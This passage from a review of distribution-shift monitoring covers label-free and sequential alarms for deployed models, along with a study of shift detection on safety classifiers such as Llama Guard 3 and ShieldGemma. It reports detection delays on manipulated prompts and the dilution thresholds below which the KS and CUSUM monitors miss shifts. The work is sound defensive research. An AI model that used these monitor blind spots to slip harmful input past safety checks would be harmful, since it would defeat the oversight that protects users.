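The filter also needs the estimated probabilities to be accurate on the new data. If a classifier labels ink-covered lesions "benign" with 0.95 confidence, the filter may estimate an accuracy near 95% when the true accuracy is 50%, and approve the classifier. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that they can offer no guarantee without some knowledge of this error. They suggest measuring it on a small labelled sample of the new data and adjusting the margin. If the estimate is correct on the test data but four points too high on the new data, the margin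 for an acceptable loss of five points shrinks to one point.

Monitoring a continuous stream requires a further change, because each repeated test adds another chance of a false alarm. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses bounds that hold at all times simultaneously, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. A second model flags answers it predicts have large errors, and the monitor tracks how often it does this. In tests on United States census data from different states and years, the monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. The limit on false alarms holds only if the second model doesn't mistakenly flag good answers more often after the shift.

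A few true labels can remove the need for such assumptions. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a small labelled sample with many model-generated labels. Without making assumptions about the data, they prove a limit on false alarms but not on missed shifts.

### Shift alarms for safety classifiers

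Safety classifiers look for harmful content in the text that people send to a language model. Leong (2026) tested shift alarms on four of them in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. Two, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, are small classifiers with 86 million parameters, and the other two, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, are language models with eight or nine billion. Combining the four classifiers with five kinds of shift, 20 random seeds and two window sizes gave 800 test conditions.

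Each condition had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. The monitor used a KS test to compare the classifier's scores on the latest 100 or 200 prompts with those from the start of the stream. Leong counted a detection only if the monitor raised its alarm after the shift began and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. By this standard, the monitor succeeded in 694 conditions, or 86.8%. It never missed a shift entirely. In the other 106 conditions, it raised an alarm too early, on the unshifted stream, or both.

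With the smaller window, the average delay was 40 prompts, so the monitor typically raised an alarm when about 40 of the latest 100 prompts were shifted. The delay depended on the classifier and the kind of shift. The table gives the delay for three of the five kinds, averaged over both window sizes.

| Classifier | Rephrased text | Mixed languages | Deliberately manipulated text |
|---|---|---|---|
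| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 28 |

Detecting rephrased text took more than twice as long with the language models as with DeBERTa, but detecting manipulated text was quicker with the language models. The delay measured with one classifier therefore does not reliably predict the delay with another.

These figures show how well the monitor detects a change in the distribution of scores, not a loss of accuracy, as Leong says. The shifted prompts were mostly harmful, whereas the earlier ones were harmless, so even a classifier that recognised every harmful prompt would set off the alarm.

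Every prompt after the starting point was shifted, which is the easiest case for batch detection. In a simulation that mixed shifted prompts with ordinary ones, the KS test detected at least 80% of the shifts only when shifted prompts made up at least 20% of the stream. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, reached that detection rate at 4%, but took about 930 prompts.

Leong built a stream of ordinary prompts from five sources, including creative writing and computer code, and kept only those that DeBERTa scored as safe. On this stream, the KS test's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. CUSUM's false alarm rate reached 100% in one run but stayed below 7% in another, and Leong did not resolve the conflict. Setting the KS test's threshold on a representative sample of the mixed traffic lowered that test's false alarm rate to 2.6%.
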